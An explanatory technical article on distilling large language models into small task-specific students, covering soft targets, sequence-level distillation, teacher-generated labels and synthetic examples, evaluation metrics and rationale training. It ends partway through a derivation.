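# Distilling large language models into small task-specific models with generated labels and rationales

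## How a small model learns from a large model's text

Knowledge distillation trains a small model to reproduce what a larger one does. In the form now common for language tasks, a large language model, the *teacher*, writes answers, explanations or whole training examples for one task, such as sorting customer messages or summarising reports. Developers then train a much smaller model, the *student*, on that text and use it for the task in place of the teacher. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, gives the usual reasons for doing this: a small model costs less to run, can stay on an organisation's own machines when the data is private, and is easier to update. Lu adds that small models with strong training often outperform larger general-purpose models in their own speciality. How close a student's performance comes to its teacher's varies widely from task to task and also depends on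 how the scores are compared.

A language model is a program that takes some text and computes a probability for every possible next *token*. A token can be a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark, and is about four characters long by the rule of thumb in Google Cloud's *GenerationConfig* documentation. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's *parameters* are the numbers that determine the probabilities. Its size is the number of parameters, which ranges from a few million in some older systems to many billions in current ones.

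There are two common ways to get a trained model to do a particular job. *Prompting* means putting instructions, and sometimes a few worked examples, into the model's input, without changing its parameters. *Fine-tuning* means training the model further on examples of the job, each consisting of an input $x$ and a target text $y$. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which is small when the model gives the target a high probability. In this kind of distillation, a large model generates target texts for fine-tuning a small one.

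### From the teacher's probabilities to the teacher's sentences

The name "distillation" and the basic recipe come from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who credit Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version. They worked with classifiers, which assign a probability to each of a fixed set of classes, and observed that the probabilities of the wrong classes also carry information. A good image model gives a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. An ordinary training label ("BMW") leaves this out, so Hinton and colleagues trained the student on all the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets.

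A confident teacher makes this awkward, because probabilities of one in a million barely affect training. Their fix was a *temperature* $T$ in the formula that turns the network's raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose the raw scores are 5 for BMW, 2 for garbage truck and −1 for carrot. At the normal setting, $T=1$, the probabilities are about 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At $T=5$ they are about 54%, 30% and 16%, so the student can learn more from the probabilities of the less likely classes. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and uses $T=1$ after training. If the true labels are available, a second, lower-weighted term in the objective trains the student to predict them too.

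On handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training and 74 after training on soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training data. Surprisingly, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected one number, its built-in tendency to answer "3", which was far too low. The soft targets for the other digits evidently contained enough information about what a 3 looks like. In a speech-recognition experiment, a model trained on 3% of the data reached 44.5% accuracy with ordinary labels and 57.0% with soft targets. The same model reached 58.9% with all the data and ordinary labels.

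A classifier makes one choice per input. A model that writes makes hundreds, and Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out what to do about that for machine translation. One option is to apply the 2015 recipe at every word, matching the teacher's probabilities for each next word in a human translation. But errors early in a sentence spread to the rest of it, so what one would really like the student to match is the teacher's distribution $q$ over whole translations $t$ of a source sentence $s$:

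$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} q(t \mid s)\,\log p(t \mid s)$$

The sum runs over every possible translation, so it can't be computed. Kim and Rush replaced the whole distribution with a single sentence $\hat{y}$, the best one they could find by beam search, which keeps several promising partial sentences at each step. The loss becomes $-\log p(\hat{y} \mid s)$, the ordinary fine-tuning loss with the teacher's sentence in place of the human translation. The method is to train a teacher, have it translate the training set, and train the student on those translations as if people had written them.

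This looks like a very poor approximation, since in English–German translation the teacher's chosen sentence held only about 1.3% of its total probability. The method still worked, at least on the larger task. The scores below are BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations. The English–German student had 84 million parameters and its teacher had 221 million, while the Thai–English student had 8 million and its teacher had 47 million.

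| Task | Student, human translations only | Student, plus word-level matching | Student, teacher's sentences | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 17.6 | 17.7 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Thai to English | 12.7 | 13.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |

Kim and Rush suspected that a small model does better when it uses its few parameters to model the translations the teacher prefers instead of the full range of possible ones. Their measurements fit this. The English–German student put 16.9% of its probability on its own top sentence after distillation, against 0.9% before. It could therefore pick the most likely word at each step instead of using beam search, which made it about ten times as fast as the teacher (1,051 words a second against 102) with a loss of 0.6 BLEU. But it became much worse at predicting human translations, as its perplexity, a measure of surprise at real text, rose from 8.2 to 22.7.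 Distillation can thus improve a student at its task while making it a worse general model of language. On Thai, where the training set was small, matching the teacher's probabilities word by word worked slightly better than training on its sentences, and combining the two worked best (14.2 BLEU).

### Why text is now the usual channel

Lu points out that if the teacher samples its sentences at random, training on them has the same objective on average as matching the teacher's full probabilities. But the student learns less from each example, because it sees only one token at each position instead of the probabilities of all possible tokens.

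People who run both models on their own machines can train the small one on the large one's text or its token probabilities, but customers of a commercial model mostly have only the text. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference, developers can request probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and support varies by model. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, lists the option as unsupported for the reasoning models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists the same option as "Ignored". Google Cloud, however, lets developers choose how many top probabilities to receive. Most frontier models expose no raw scores at all, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

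Matching probabilities position by position requires both models to split text into the same tokens, and models from different families do not. The student may treat "120" as a single token while the teacher splits it into "1", "2" and "0", so the teacher has no single probability to compare with the student's. *CSD* (Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) instead compares probabilities over stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models. In this example, it holds "1" and "2" fixed, varies the last digit, and compares the student's probabilities for 120 to 129 with the teacher's for the corresponding three-token sequences, each calculated by multiplying the three token probabilities. All remaining probability goes into a single leftover category. In tests that paired two small students with two teachers from other families, the method outperformed the best competing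 method by up to 1.8 points.

Yang and colleagues also found that keeping only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens lowered the average score by 1.74% relative to keeping them all, so a limit of 20 tokens probably doesn't rule the approach out. But the approach doesn't work with models that return no probabilities, which include many that people would most like to use as teachers. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes the channel from such models as "only textual".

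Text has drawbacks that soft targets only partly share. It mixes the teacher's decisions with its phrasing and tone, and a small student has to learn both at once. Lu cites evidence that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. Lu also describes a problem that grows with the length of the answer. The student trains only on situations the teacher gets into, so after an early mistake it faces situations it never saw in training. A commercial teacher's explanation is an account it writes for the developer, not a record of how it reached its answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide states that the company does not expose the raw reasoning tokens, only a summary on request.

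### One message, three training records

For example, an online shop might want a small model to sort customer messages into four groups: billing, delivery, returns and faults. One customer might write, "My card shows two charges for one kettle. The kettle is fine, I just want the second one back."

| Record | What the student reads | What the student learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The customer's message | Billing |
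| Rationale and label | The customer's message | The customer is keeping the kettle, so there is nothing to return. "The second one" means the second charge. Billing |
| Synthetic example | "Why did you take £34 on Monday and again on Tuesday? I ordered once." | Billing |

A *label* is the answer the task asks for, which is a class here but can be a number or a chosen option in other tasks. A *rationale* is the teacher's written reasoning for an answer, which many papers call a chain of thought. The rationale is useful in this case because the words "want the second one back" on their own suggest returns. A *synthetic example* is one in which a model wrote both the input and the answer, which helps a shop that has few real messages to train on.

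*Label-only training* uses only answers, from either people or the teacher. *Rationale distillation* trains the student on the teacher's reasoning, usually together with the labels, and developers differ on how to combine the two. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) describe rationale distillation as a special case of Kim and Rush's method that uses a sampled explanation instead of the best translation.

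Real customers misspell things, complain about two problems at once and forget to say what they bought. If the teacher generates only tidy messages, the student won't be trained on messages like these. This mismatch between training data and the inputs a model receives in use is called *distribution shift*. It can also happen when the training messages are real, for instance if the shop starts selling something new.

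No choice of record will help with facts that are absent from the input. If the task were to say whether the refund has gone out, the answer would be in the shop's payment system, not in the message. Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026) prove more generally in *Position* that when the right answer depends on outside information that the input does not determine, any model working from the input alone must make some errors. This applies to both the teacher and the student.

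### What to compare the student with

A distilled student's score means little without four other scores from the same test. The answers in that test must not come from the teacher, because the score would then measure only agreement with the teacher, as *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) points out.

One baseline for a distilled student is the teacher's own score with a good prompt, because the student will replace the teacher. Another is the score of the *untuned student*, the small model before any training on the task. Distillation has to beat this score but does not always do so. Kajitsuka and colleagues added this baseline to published experiments on mathematics problems, which had compared distilled students only with one another, and found that in most configurations the students did worse after distillation than before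 it.

The remaining two comparisons show whether distillation was necessary. The first is a student fine-tuned on human labels, which shows what the teacher's text added over ordinary training data. *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* (2026) includes this comparison, fine-tuning the same three small models directly without distillation, and also tests large models with prompts. The second is the untuned student with a few examples in its prompt, which shows whether any training was needed. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), which distilled models to tag short texts, a very small model classified tone correctly 32.6% of the time untuned, 34.1% after distillation, and 74.7% with two or three examples in its prompt and no training.

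### Two meanings of "retained performance"

Reports of distillation often give the percentage of the teacher's performance that the student retains, and there are two quite different ways to compute it. Say the untuned student scores 60 on the shop's test, the distilled student 78 and the teacher 85. Dividing the student's score by the teacher's gives 78/85, or 92%. The other figure is the *share of the gap closed*:

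$$\frac{\text{distilled student} - \text{untuned student}}{\text{teacher} - \text{untuned student}} = \frac{78 - 60}{85 - 60} = \frac{18}{25} = 72\%$$

The 92% includes the 71% of the teacher's score that the student reached before fine-tuning. If the student had started at 75 instead of 60 and finished at the same score, the ratio would still be 92%, but the share of the gap closed would fall to 30%. The ratio shows how much worse performance would be if the student replaced the teacher, while the share of the gap closed shows how much of the available improvement distillation delivered.

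A small model can easily reach a high percentage of its teacher's accuracy, even without distillation. On the 10,000 test images of the 2015 digit experiment, the distilled network had 99.9% of its teacher's accuracy, but the same small network with ordinary training had 99.2%. Distillation closed 91% of the gap between the ordinarily trained network and the teacher. In the speech experiment, distillation raised accuracy from 58.9% to 60.8%. The teacher, an average of ten models, reached 61.1%, so distillation closed 86% of the gap. Kim and Rush's student closed 74% of the gap on English–German and 23% on Thai–English. All four figures start from a small model already trained on the human data, so they are not directly comparable with the shop's 72%, which starts from an untuned model.

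The ratio of a student's score to its teacher's can also be high when the student has learned almost nothing. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, the distilled student scored 72.4% at judging how urgent a text was and its teacher scored 67.7%, a ratio of 107%. But most of the test items had the same label, and always giving that label would have scored about 74%.

The share of the gap usefully goes negative when distillation makes a student worse, but it becomes erratic when the teacher is only slightly better than the untuned student. If the untuned student scores 60 and the teacher 62, a one-point change in the distilled student's score moves the share by 50 percentage points. Chance alone can move a score by much more than a point. The 34.1% for tone comes from three training runs with different random seeds, and their results ranged from 11.8% to 58.1%.

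## Producing labels and synthetic examples with a large model

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example uses a teacher to label 30,000 old, unsorted customer messages. The student's accuracy depends heavily on which mistakes the teacher makes. The student can end up more accurate than the teacher if the mistakes are scattered, but it learns any pattern they follow.

### Labelling inputs that already exist

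To limit distribution shift, the shop should start with real messages, including untidy ones. In *Distilling Large Language Models for Biomedical Knowledge Extraction*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted a student that lists the harmful effects of each drug mentioned in a medical text. They searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for case reports on adverse drug effects and found about 50,000 abstracts. They split these into sentences and kept the ones that contained a drug name from a standard list.

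In *UniversalNER*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted a general student model for *named entity recognition*, which means finding the people, places, diseases, products and other named things in a text. They did not know in advance where people would use it, so they drew 50,000 random passages from the Pile, a collection of 22 English data sets.

Next, someone labels a small sample by hand, perhaps a few hundred messages, and the developers test labelling prompts on it. Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe this procedure in *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*. They start with a detailed prompt for the task, choose the teacher's settings by its score on an evaluation set, compare variants of the prompt, and run the best one on all the training inputs. The hand-labelled sample also shows how often the teacher is wrong, and on which messages. It can't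 serve as the final test set because the developers have tuned the prompt to it.

The prompt can make a large difference to label quality. On the drug task, GPT-3.5's F1 score rose from 78.2 with instructions alone to 85.2 when Gu and colleagues added five randomly chosen worked examples. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the right items and few wrong ones.) They also told the model to answer "none" if a sentence contained no adverse effect, which reduced invented answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got the position of an effect in the sentence wrong, so Gu and colleagues asked only for the words and had a program find them in the text. For classification, developers can restrict the output to the class names, as *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) did with GPT-3.

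A prompt also has to state the conventions of the task, because the teacher can't infer them on its own. Zhou and colleagues found that some data sets label "she" as a person and others don't, and that some label "3 pm" as a time while others label only named periods such as Christmas. In the shop's case, a message about a double charge on a returned kettle could go under billing or returns, so the prompt has to specify which.

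All this makes the labelling prompt long, but the student doesn't need it. Shirgaonkar and colleagues label with the long prompt and then train the student on a short one, which saves tokens every time the student runs.

At a sampling temperature above zero, a language model can give different answers to the same question. Developers can use this to improve labels, for example by asking five times and taking the most common answer. If each answer were wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of five would be wrong only 5.8% of the time. In practice, the answers come from the same model and the same message, so they often share the same mistake, and voting removes only mistakes that vary between attempts. Zhou et al. and Shirgaonkar et al. set the temperature to zero instead of voting, to get repeatable output.

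Disagreement between repeated answers is a useful sign that a label may be wrong, and so is a low probability, where the model reports one. Wang, Liu and colleagues sorted GPT-3's labels by the score it gave the chosen label. On three classification tasks, the most confident tenth of the labels were 95%, 90% and 95% accurate, and the least confident were much worse. They then replaced the least confident labels with human ones. A student trained this way was 80% accurate at sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, compared with 77% when they spent the same money on human labels for randomly chosen questions. If the teacher returns no probabilities, agreement between repeated answers has to be used instead.

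Dropping doubtful items takes less work than relabelling them, but it can distort the training set if most of them belong to one class. Feng (2026), in *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit*, gives reason to be careful. The 64-million-parameter student had to decide whether restaurant reviews supported a claim, refuted it or did not contain enough information, and whether they were enough to answer a request for a recommendation. Feng collected three teacher answers for each of 4,330 training items and used 353 human-labelled items to train a filter that estimated which answers were correct. The filter removed about a third of the answers, and the rest were weighted in proportion to their estimated correctness.

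Accuracy rose by 16.6 percentage points compared with using all the answers. But the student did not correctly identify any refuted claims in three training runs, and in two of them it answered "not enough information" for all 167 test claims. That answer was correct for 89 claims, so the problem did not show in the accuracy. The decision rule may be partly responsible, because it chose "not enough information" unless another answer had a probability of at least 55%. A student trained on the original labels, without a teacher, had the best average F1 across the five labels (0.586), even though people had checked only 353 of the original ones.

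The last step before training is to balance the classes. If most of the shop's messages are about delivery, the training set will contain few about faults, and the shop can label more of those or use fewer delivery messages. The test set should keep the natural proportions. In extraction tasks, the missing examples are often those with nothing to extract. Zhou and colleagues' teacher listed only the kinds of entity that a passage contained, so the student's training data had no questions whose correct answer was an empty list. They added questions about absent kinds of entity. The student's average F1 was 31.5 without these questions, 47.7 when they chose the absent kinds at random, and 53.4 when they chose common kinds more often than rare ones.

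### When there are no inputs to label

A new shop has no messages, so the teacher has to write them. *ZeroGen* (Ye, Gao et al., 2022) generated examples by choosing the label first. For film reviews, it picked "positive" or "negative" at random. If the label was "positive", it prompted the model with "The movie review in positive sentiment is:" followed by an opening quotation mark, and whatever the model wrote before the closing quotation mark became a training example with that label. The classes were balanced because each label was picked equally often. For tasks with two texts, such as a passage and a question about it, *ZeroGen* took the passage from existing text and had the model write the question.

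Ye and colleagues generated 200,000 examples per task. DistilBERT (66 million parameters), trained on examples from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), classified 84.3% of IMDb film reviews correctly. GPT-2 XL itself scored 80.6% when prompted directly, and DistilBERT reached 87.2% after training on 25,000 human-labelled reviews. On a harder task, finding the answer to a question in a passage, the student gave exactly the right answer 25.5% of the time, against 76.3% after training on human data. Using a teacher with 175 billion parameters raised the student's question-answering score to 33.3% but lowered its film-review score to 80.0%. They conclude that a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

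#### Why generated inputs are too uniform

When developers use the same prompt for every example, they sample from the same distribution each time, and typical texts are the most likely results. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, asked ChatGPT for *New York Times* stories, specifying only the topic. All three of the examples they print for "federal budget" open in Washington with a new national budget. The real articles in that class include one about Detroit's creditors and one about the Postal Service running out of money.

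They found that the generated text was geographically skewed and less varied than real text. An automatic classifier placed 68% of the generated news stories in North America and 0.7% in Africa. The generated set contained 20,600 different words, against 70,800 in the same number of real articles. They also measured the similarity of Reddit-style posts on a scale where unrelated texts score about 0 and identical ones score 1. Two generated posts from the same class scored 0.82 on average, and two real ones scored 0.26.

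One remedy is to make the teacher's choice of words more random, but then more of the texts fail to match their labels. Ye and colleagues measured both effects on film reviews. The overlap column below shows how similar each review's wording is to that of the others, so lower values mean more variety. A classifier trained on human data judged whether the reviews matched their labels.

| How the teacher chose each token | Overlap between reviews | Reviews matching their label | Student's accuracy |
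|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely | 0.92 | 99.7% | 74.4% |
| Sampled from the 5 most likely | 0.59 | 94.5% | 79.5% |
| Sampled from the 40 most likely | 0.25 | 84.9% | 83.7% |
| Human-written reviews | 0.30 | 92.4% | 87.2% |

The top row has nearly perfect labels but the worst student, because its reviews were almost all alike. But more randomness does not always help. On a task of judging whether a passage answers a question, sampling from the top 5 tokens gave a better student than sampling from the top 40 (71.8% against 70.4%). Yu and colleagues found that raising ChatGPT's temperature made little difference.

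#### Varying the prompt

Changing the prompt from one example to the next usually works better than reusing the same one. Ye and colleagues had the model invent a film title and then write a review of that film, which raised the student's accuracy from 81.8% to 83.4%.

Yu and colleagues turned this into a general method called *attribute-controlled prompting*. They asked ChatGPT which features matter for a kind of text and picked the best suggestions, which for news were subtopic, length, style and location. ChatGPT then listed possible values for each feature, which gave 600 combinations for each news topic. Each request for an example used a random combination, such as a short piece of investigative journalism about defence spending, set in North America.

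Some values cause wrong labels because they fit more than one class. For example, "effect of trade tariffs on manufacturing companies" is a plausible subtopic for the class "economy", but it also fits "international business". Yu and colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT whether each value also fit any of the five most similar classes, and dropped the values that did. On product reviews, this check alone raised the student's accuracy from 61.7% to 66.1%.

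The table gives accuracy for a BERT student with roughly 110 million parameters on four tasks with many classes. The synthetic training sets were the same size as the human-labelled ones, which ranged from 9,000 to 27,000 examples.

| Texts (number of classes) | ChatGPT, prompted directly | Student, same prompt every time | Student, varied prompts | Student, human-labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
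| News articles (26) | 74.2% | 75.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Amazon reviews (23) | 59.6% | 57.3% | 66.1% | 82.2% |
| Reddit posts (45) | 67.0% | 53.5% | 63.3% | 84.2% |
| StackExchange questions (50) | 44.7% | 42.9% | 49.0% | 67.6% |

Varied prompts improved the student on every task, and even with 5% of the ChatGPT spending they did at least as well as the single prompt did with the full amount. The student beat its teacher on three of the four tasks. It remained well behind the student trained on human-labelled texts on every task except news, and the gap on Reddit posts was 21 points. The human-labelled texts came from the same websites as the test texts, an advantage that synthetic texts can't fully match. Adding the synthetic examples to the human-labelled ones helped on all four tasks, and raised accuracy on StackExchange from 67.6% to 76.9%.

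Other work addresses wrong labels in synthetic data. *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning* (2022) reports that a student trained on ZeroGen's examples gets rapidly worse after several passes through the data, as it starts to fit the bad ones. The paper's method learns a weight for each example so that bad ones count for less. *UniGen* (2024) relabels the generated examples instead. When Yu and colleagues tried the weighting method on their own tasks, it barely helped on news (75.8%, against 75.5% without it) and hurt on Amazon reviews (54.3% against 57.3%). Varied prompts added more than five points on both, so lack of variety was the bigger problem on these tasks.

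#### Writing new tasks as well as new inputs

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) needed even more variety because they wanted a model that would follow any kind of instruction. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and an example. At each step, they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the growing pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3, and had it write more. They rejected any new instruction whose wording overlapped too much with an existing one (a score of 0.7 or more on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1).

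GPT-3 then wrote the examples. When it wrote the input first, the examples for classification tasks tended to favor one label. For instance, when asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, it mostly wrote correct ones. So for classification, Wang, Kordi and colleagues had it list the possible labels first and then write an input for each, much as in ZeroGen.

The process yielded 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. When one of the researchers checked 200 of them, 92% of the instructions described a sensible task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable and only 54% of the examples were right in every part. Training on this flawed data still raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score (out of 100) on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of a version that OpenAI had trained with human-written data. GPT-3 was both teacher and student in this experiment, so the result is weak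 evidence about small models. Alpaca, a smaller model distilled from an OpenAI model, was later trained on instructions generated the same way.

### How these students score

The first large tests used GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared its labels with human ones on nine tasks, six of them classification, using up to 5,120 labelled inputs and student models with a few hundred million parameters. GPT-3's labels were much cheaper, so on a small budget, students trained on them did better than students trained on human labels. On film-review sentiment, for the price of ten human labels, the researchers could buy enough GPT-3 labels to train a student that performed as well as one trained on about 250 human labels. With a large budget, students trained on human labels did better because those labels were more accurate. Students trained on enough GPT-3 labels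 often did better than GPT-3 itself.

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write the inputs as well as the outputs. The data were short statements about everyday cause and effect, such as "X starts running, so X gets in shape". The largest GPT-3 model wrote 165,000 events, and a smaller, cheaper version wrote 6.5 million completions for them. Human raters accepted 78.5% of a sample, compared with 86.8% for an existing collection of 600,000 statements written by people.

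West and colleagues then collected 10,000 human judgements of the generated statements and trained a second model, the *critic*, to predict them. Keeping only the 38% of statements that the critic rated highest raised acceptance to 96.4% and left a collection four times the size of the human one. Filtering also raised the share of clearly distinct statements from 68% to 80%.

They trained GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on different versions of the data and had people judge its answers for new events:

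| Model | Answers that people accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, untuned | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 (the teacher) | 73.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on everything GPT-3 wrote | 78.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on the human collection | 81.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on the statements the critic kept | 87.5% |

The best student outperformed its teacher, GPT-3, by half as much as GPT-3 outperformed the untuned model. Some of this gain came from the 10,000 human judgements used to train the critic, which filtered the generated text. But the student trained on unfiltered text also beat GPT-3.

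Extraction gives the closest comparison between model and human labels. Gu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label 40,000 sentences about drugs, then used them to train PubMedBERT, a model pretrained on medical literature and more than 1,000 times smaller than GPT-3.5. They repeated the experiment on three other medical tasks, using the unlabelled text of each task's training set. Zhou and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the 45,889 ChatGPT-labelled passages left after clean-up, and tested it on seven data sets not used in training. All scores are F1.

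| Task | Teacher | Student, teacher's labels | Same student, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful effects of drugs (Gu and colleagues) | 85.2 | 92.0 | 93.4 |
| Links between genes and diseases (Gu and colleagues) | 49.3 | 56.4 | – |
| Personal details in clinical notes (Gu and colleagues) | 64.2 | 73.9 | – |
| Whether one clinical sentence follows from another (Gu and colleagues) | 82.2 | 80.2 | – |
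| Named entities, seven data sets (Zhou and colleagues) | 47.5 | 53.4 | 57.2 |

The drug student came within 1.4 points of one trained on 3,417 human-labelled sentences and beat GPT-4 given five examples (86.5). It scored below its teacher only on the one non-extraction task. The choice of student also mattered, as BioGPT, another small biomedical model, scored 84.2 with the same teacher labels, slightly below the teacher.

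The student's higher average on named-entity recognition comes almost entirely from one data set of film queries, on which it scored 42.4 and ChatGPT 5.3. Without that set, the student averages 55.3 and ChatGPT 54.5, and ChatGPT did better on four of the seven sets. But on Zhou and colleagues' full benchmark of 43 data sets, the student was ahead in all nine subject areas and by 41.7 to 34.9 overall. The student that scored 57.2 was trained on human labels from other data sets, so neither student had seen examples of the exact task. Training on ChatGPT's labels first and human labels afterwards gave 61.8, better than training on either alone.

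### How a student can beat its teacher

Some of these wins have ordinary explanations. Gu and colleagues gave their student the drug names in each sentence, but the prompt they print for GPT-3.5 contains only the sentence. Their student also marks words in the text, so it cannot invent an effect that the text doesn't mention. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model built for one task has an advantage over a general model that could write anything. Sometimes the teacher produced the labels with a better prompt than the one used to score it. Shirgaonkar and colleagues trained students of 8 and 70 billion parameters on the teacher's answers to a detailed prompt that called for step-by-step reasoning. On some data sets, these students matched or beat the 405-billion-parameter teacher when it worked from a plain prompt.

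But a student can also beat its teacher on equal terms, because training averages out random errors. Take a task with two classes and write the right label $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose the teacher's label $\tilde{y}$ is wrong with probability $e$, whatever the input. For an input whose right label is $y$, the average of the teacher's labels is

$$E[\tilde{y}] = (1-e)\,y + e\,(-y) = (1-2e)\,y$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, the average still has the correct sign, but it is smaller by a factor of $1-2e$. Now take a weak clue, such as a word that is slightly more common in billing messages than in others, and let its correlation with the right label be $\rho$. Its correlation with the teacher's label is $(1-2e)\rho$. An average over $n$ examples has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the clue stands out only once $1/\sqrt{n}$ is smaller than the correlation. The number of examples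 needed is therefore roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1}{(1-2e)^2\,\rho^2}$$

If the teacher mislabels a fraction $e$ of the examples, the student needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many. This factor is 1.6 at an error rate of 10%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. A clue that has a correlation of 0.1 with the label needs on the order of 100 correctly labelled examples, or 625 if the teacher is wrong 30% of the time. Needing more examples is often acceptable, since a teacher can label many more inputs than people can. With enough examples, the student learns the underlying rule and applies it correctly even to inputs that the teacher got wrong.

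Wang, Liu and colleagues give a theorem that does not require the errors to be random. It assumes that the student always gives the same answer to inputs that are very similar to one another. It also assumes that any small group of inputs within a class has a neighbourhood of similar inputs at least $c$ times as large as the group. The student that agrees best with the teacher then satisfies

$$\text{student's error} \le \frac{2}{c-1} \times \text{teacher's error}$$

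If $c$ is 5, the student makes at most half as many errors as the teacher, and if $c$ is 3 or less, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. The teacher must also be fairly accurate, because $c$ cannot exceed $1/a$, where $a$ is the teacher's error rate on its worst class. Intuitively, a few wrongly labelled messages usually sit among many similar ones with correct labels, and a student that has to treat them all alike will give them all the majority label.

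This fails when the wrongly labelled messages mostly resemble one another. Suppose the shop also wants to flag unhappy customers, and the teacher takes sarcasm literally. It labels "Wonderful, my third broken kettle" and similar messages as "happy". Because most of its labels for these messages are wrong, more data only makes the student more confident in the wrong answer. Asking the teacher five times gives the same label each time, and a confidence filter keeps it. If the hand-labelled sample contains enough sarcastic messages, the shop can find the error there, then add an instruction to the prompt or have people label that kind of message.

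When developers can run the teacher on their own machines, they can also use human labels to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the right answer from the activations inside the teacher before the teacher writes anything. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, trained a probe on a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The probe answered 52% of a set of multiple-choice algebra problems correctly, compared with 45% for the teacher itself. Brown and Russell then trained an 86-million-parameter student on a mixture of the probe's predictions and the human labels. Across four sets of multiple-choice questions, this worked better than training on the teacher's output probabilities or on the human labels alone, especially when there was little training data.

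## Training the student on rationales as well as labels

The label "billing" on the message about the kettle does not show the student which words decided it. The student can learn this from enough labelled messages, but it may also learn to rely on something that merely tends to occur in billing messages, such as the word "card". Singh and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that training on answers alone pushes a student towards shortcuts, which can fail when the inputs change. A rationale gives the student more to learn from, but in experiments rationales have raised students' accuracy by more than 40 points on some tasks and lowered it on many others. Part of the difference comes from how the training uses them.

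### Three ways to use a rationale

Write $x_i$ for an input, $\hat{y}_i$ for its label (from a person or the teacher), $\hat{r}_i$ for the teacher's rationale and $f$ for the student. The loss $\ell$ is the usual fine-tuning loss. Label-only training on $N$ examples minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i), \hat{y}_i\big)$$

One way to add rationales is to give them to the student as an extra input:

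$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{input}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i, \hat{r}_i), \hat{y}_i\big)$$

This student learns to predict a label from a message and an explanation. The teacher still has to write an explanation for every new message, so the student does not replace the teacher.

Another way is to join the rationale and the label into a single sequence, which the student learns to write:

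$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i), [\hat{r}_i, \hat{y}_i]\big)$$

The developers no longer need the teacher after training, but the student has to write a rationale before each label.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, made the rationale a separate task. The student sees each input with the prefix [label], where the target is the label, and with the prefix [rationale], where the target is the rationale:

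$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i), \hat{r}_i\big)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rationale task. After training, the developers use only the [label] prefix, so the student generates only the label.

The rationale for the kettle message is about 27 tokens long and the label about two, so the three methods differ a good deal in running cost:

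| Method | What runs for each new message | Text written for the kettle message |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale as extra input | Teacher and student | 27 tokens by the teacher, 2 by the student |
| Single sequence | Student | 29 tokens by the student |
| Two tasks | Student | 2 tokens by the student |

The single sequence also has a weakness that shows up when its loss is split into two parts:

$$-\log p(\hat{r}, \hat{y} \mid x) = -\log p(\hat{r} \mid x) \;-\; \log p(\hat{y} \mid x, \hat{r})$$

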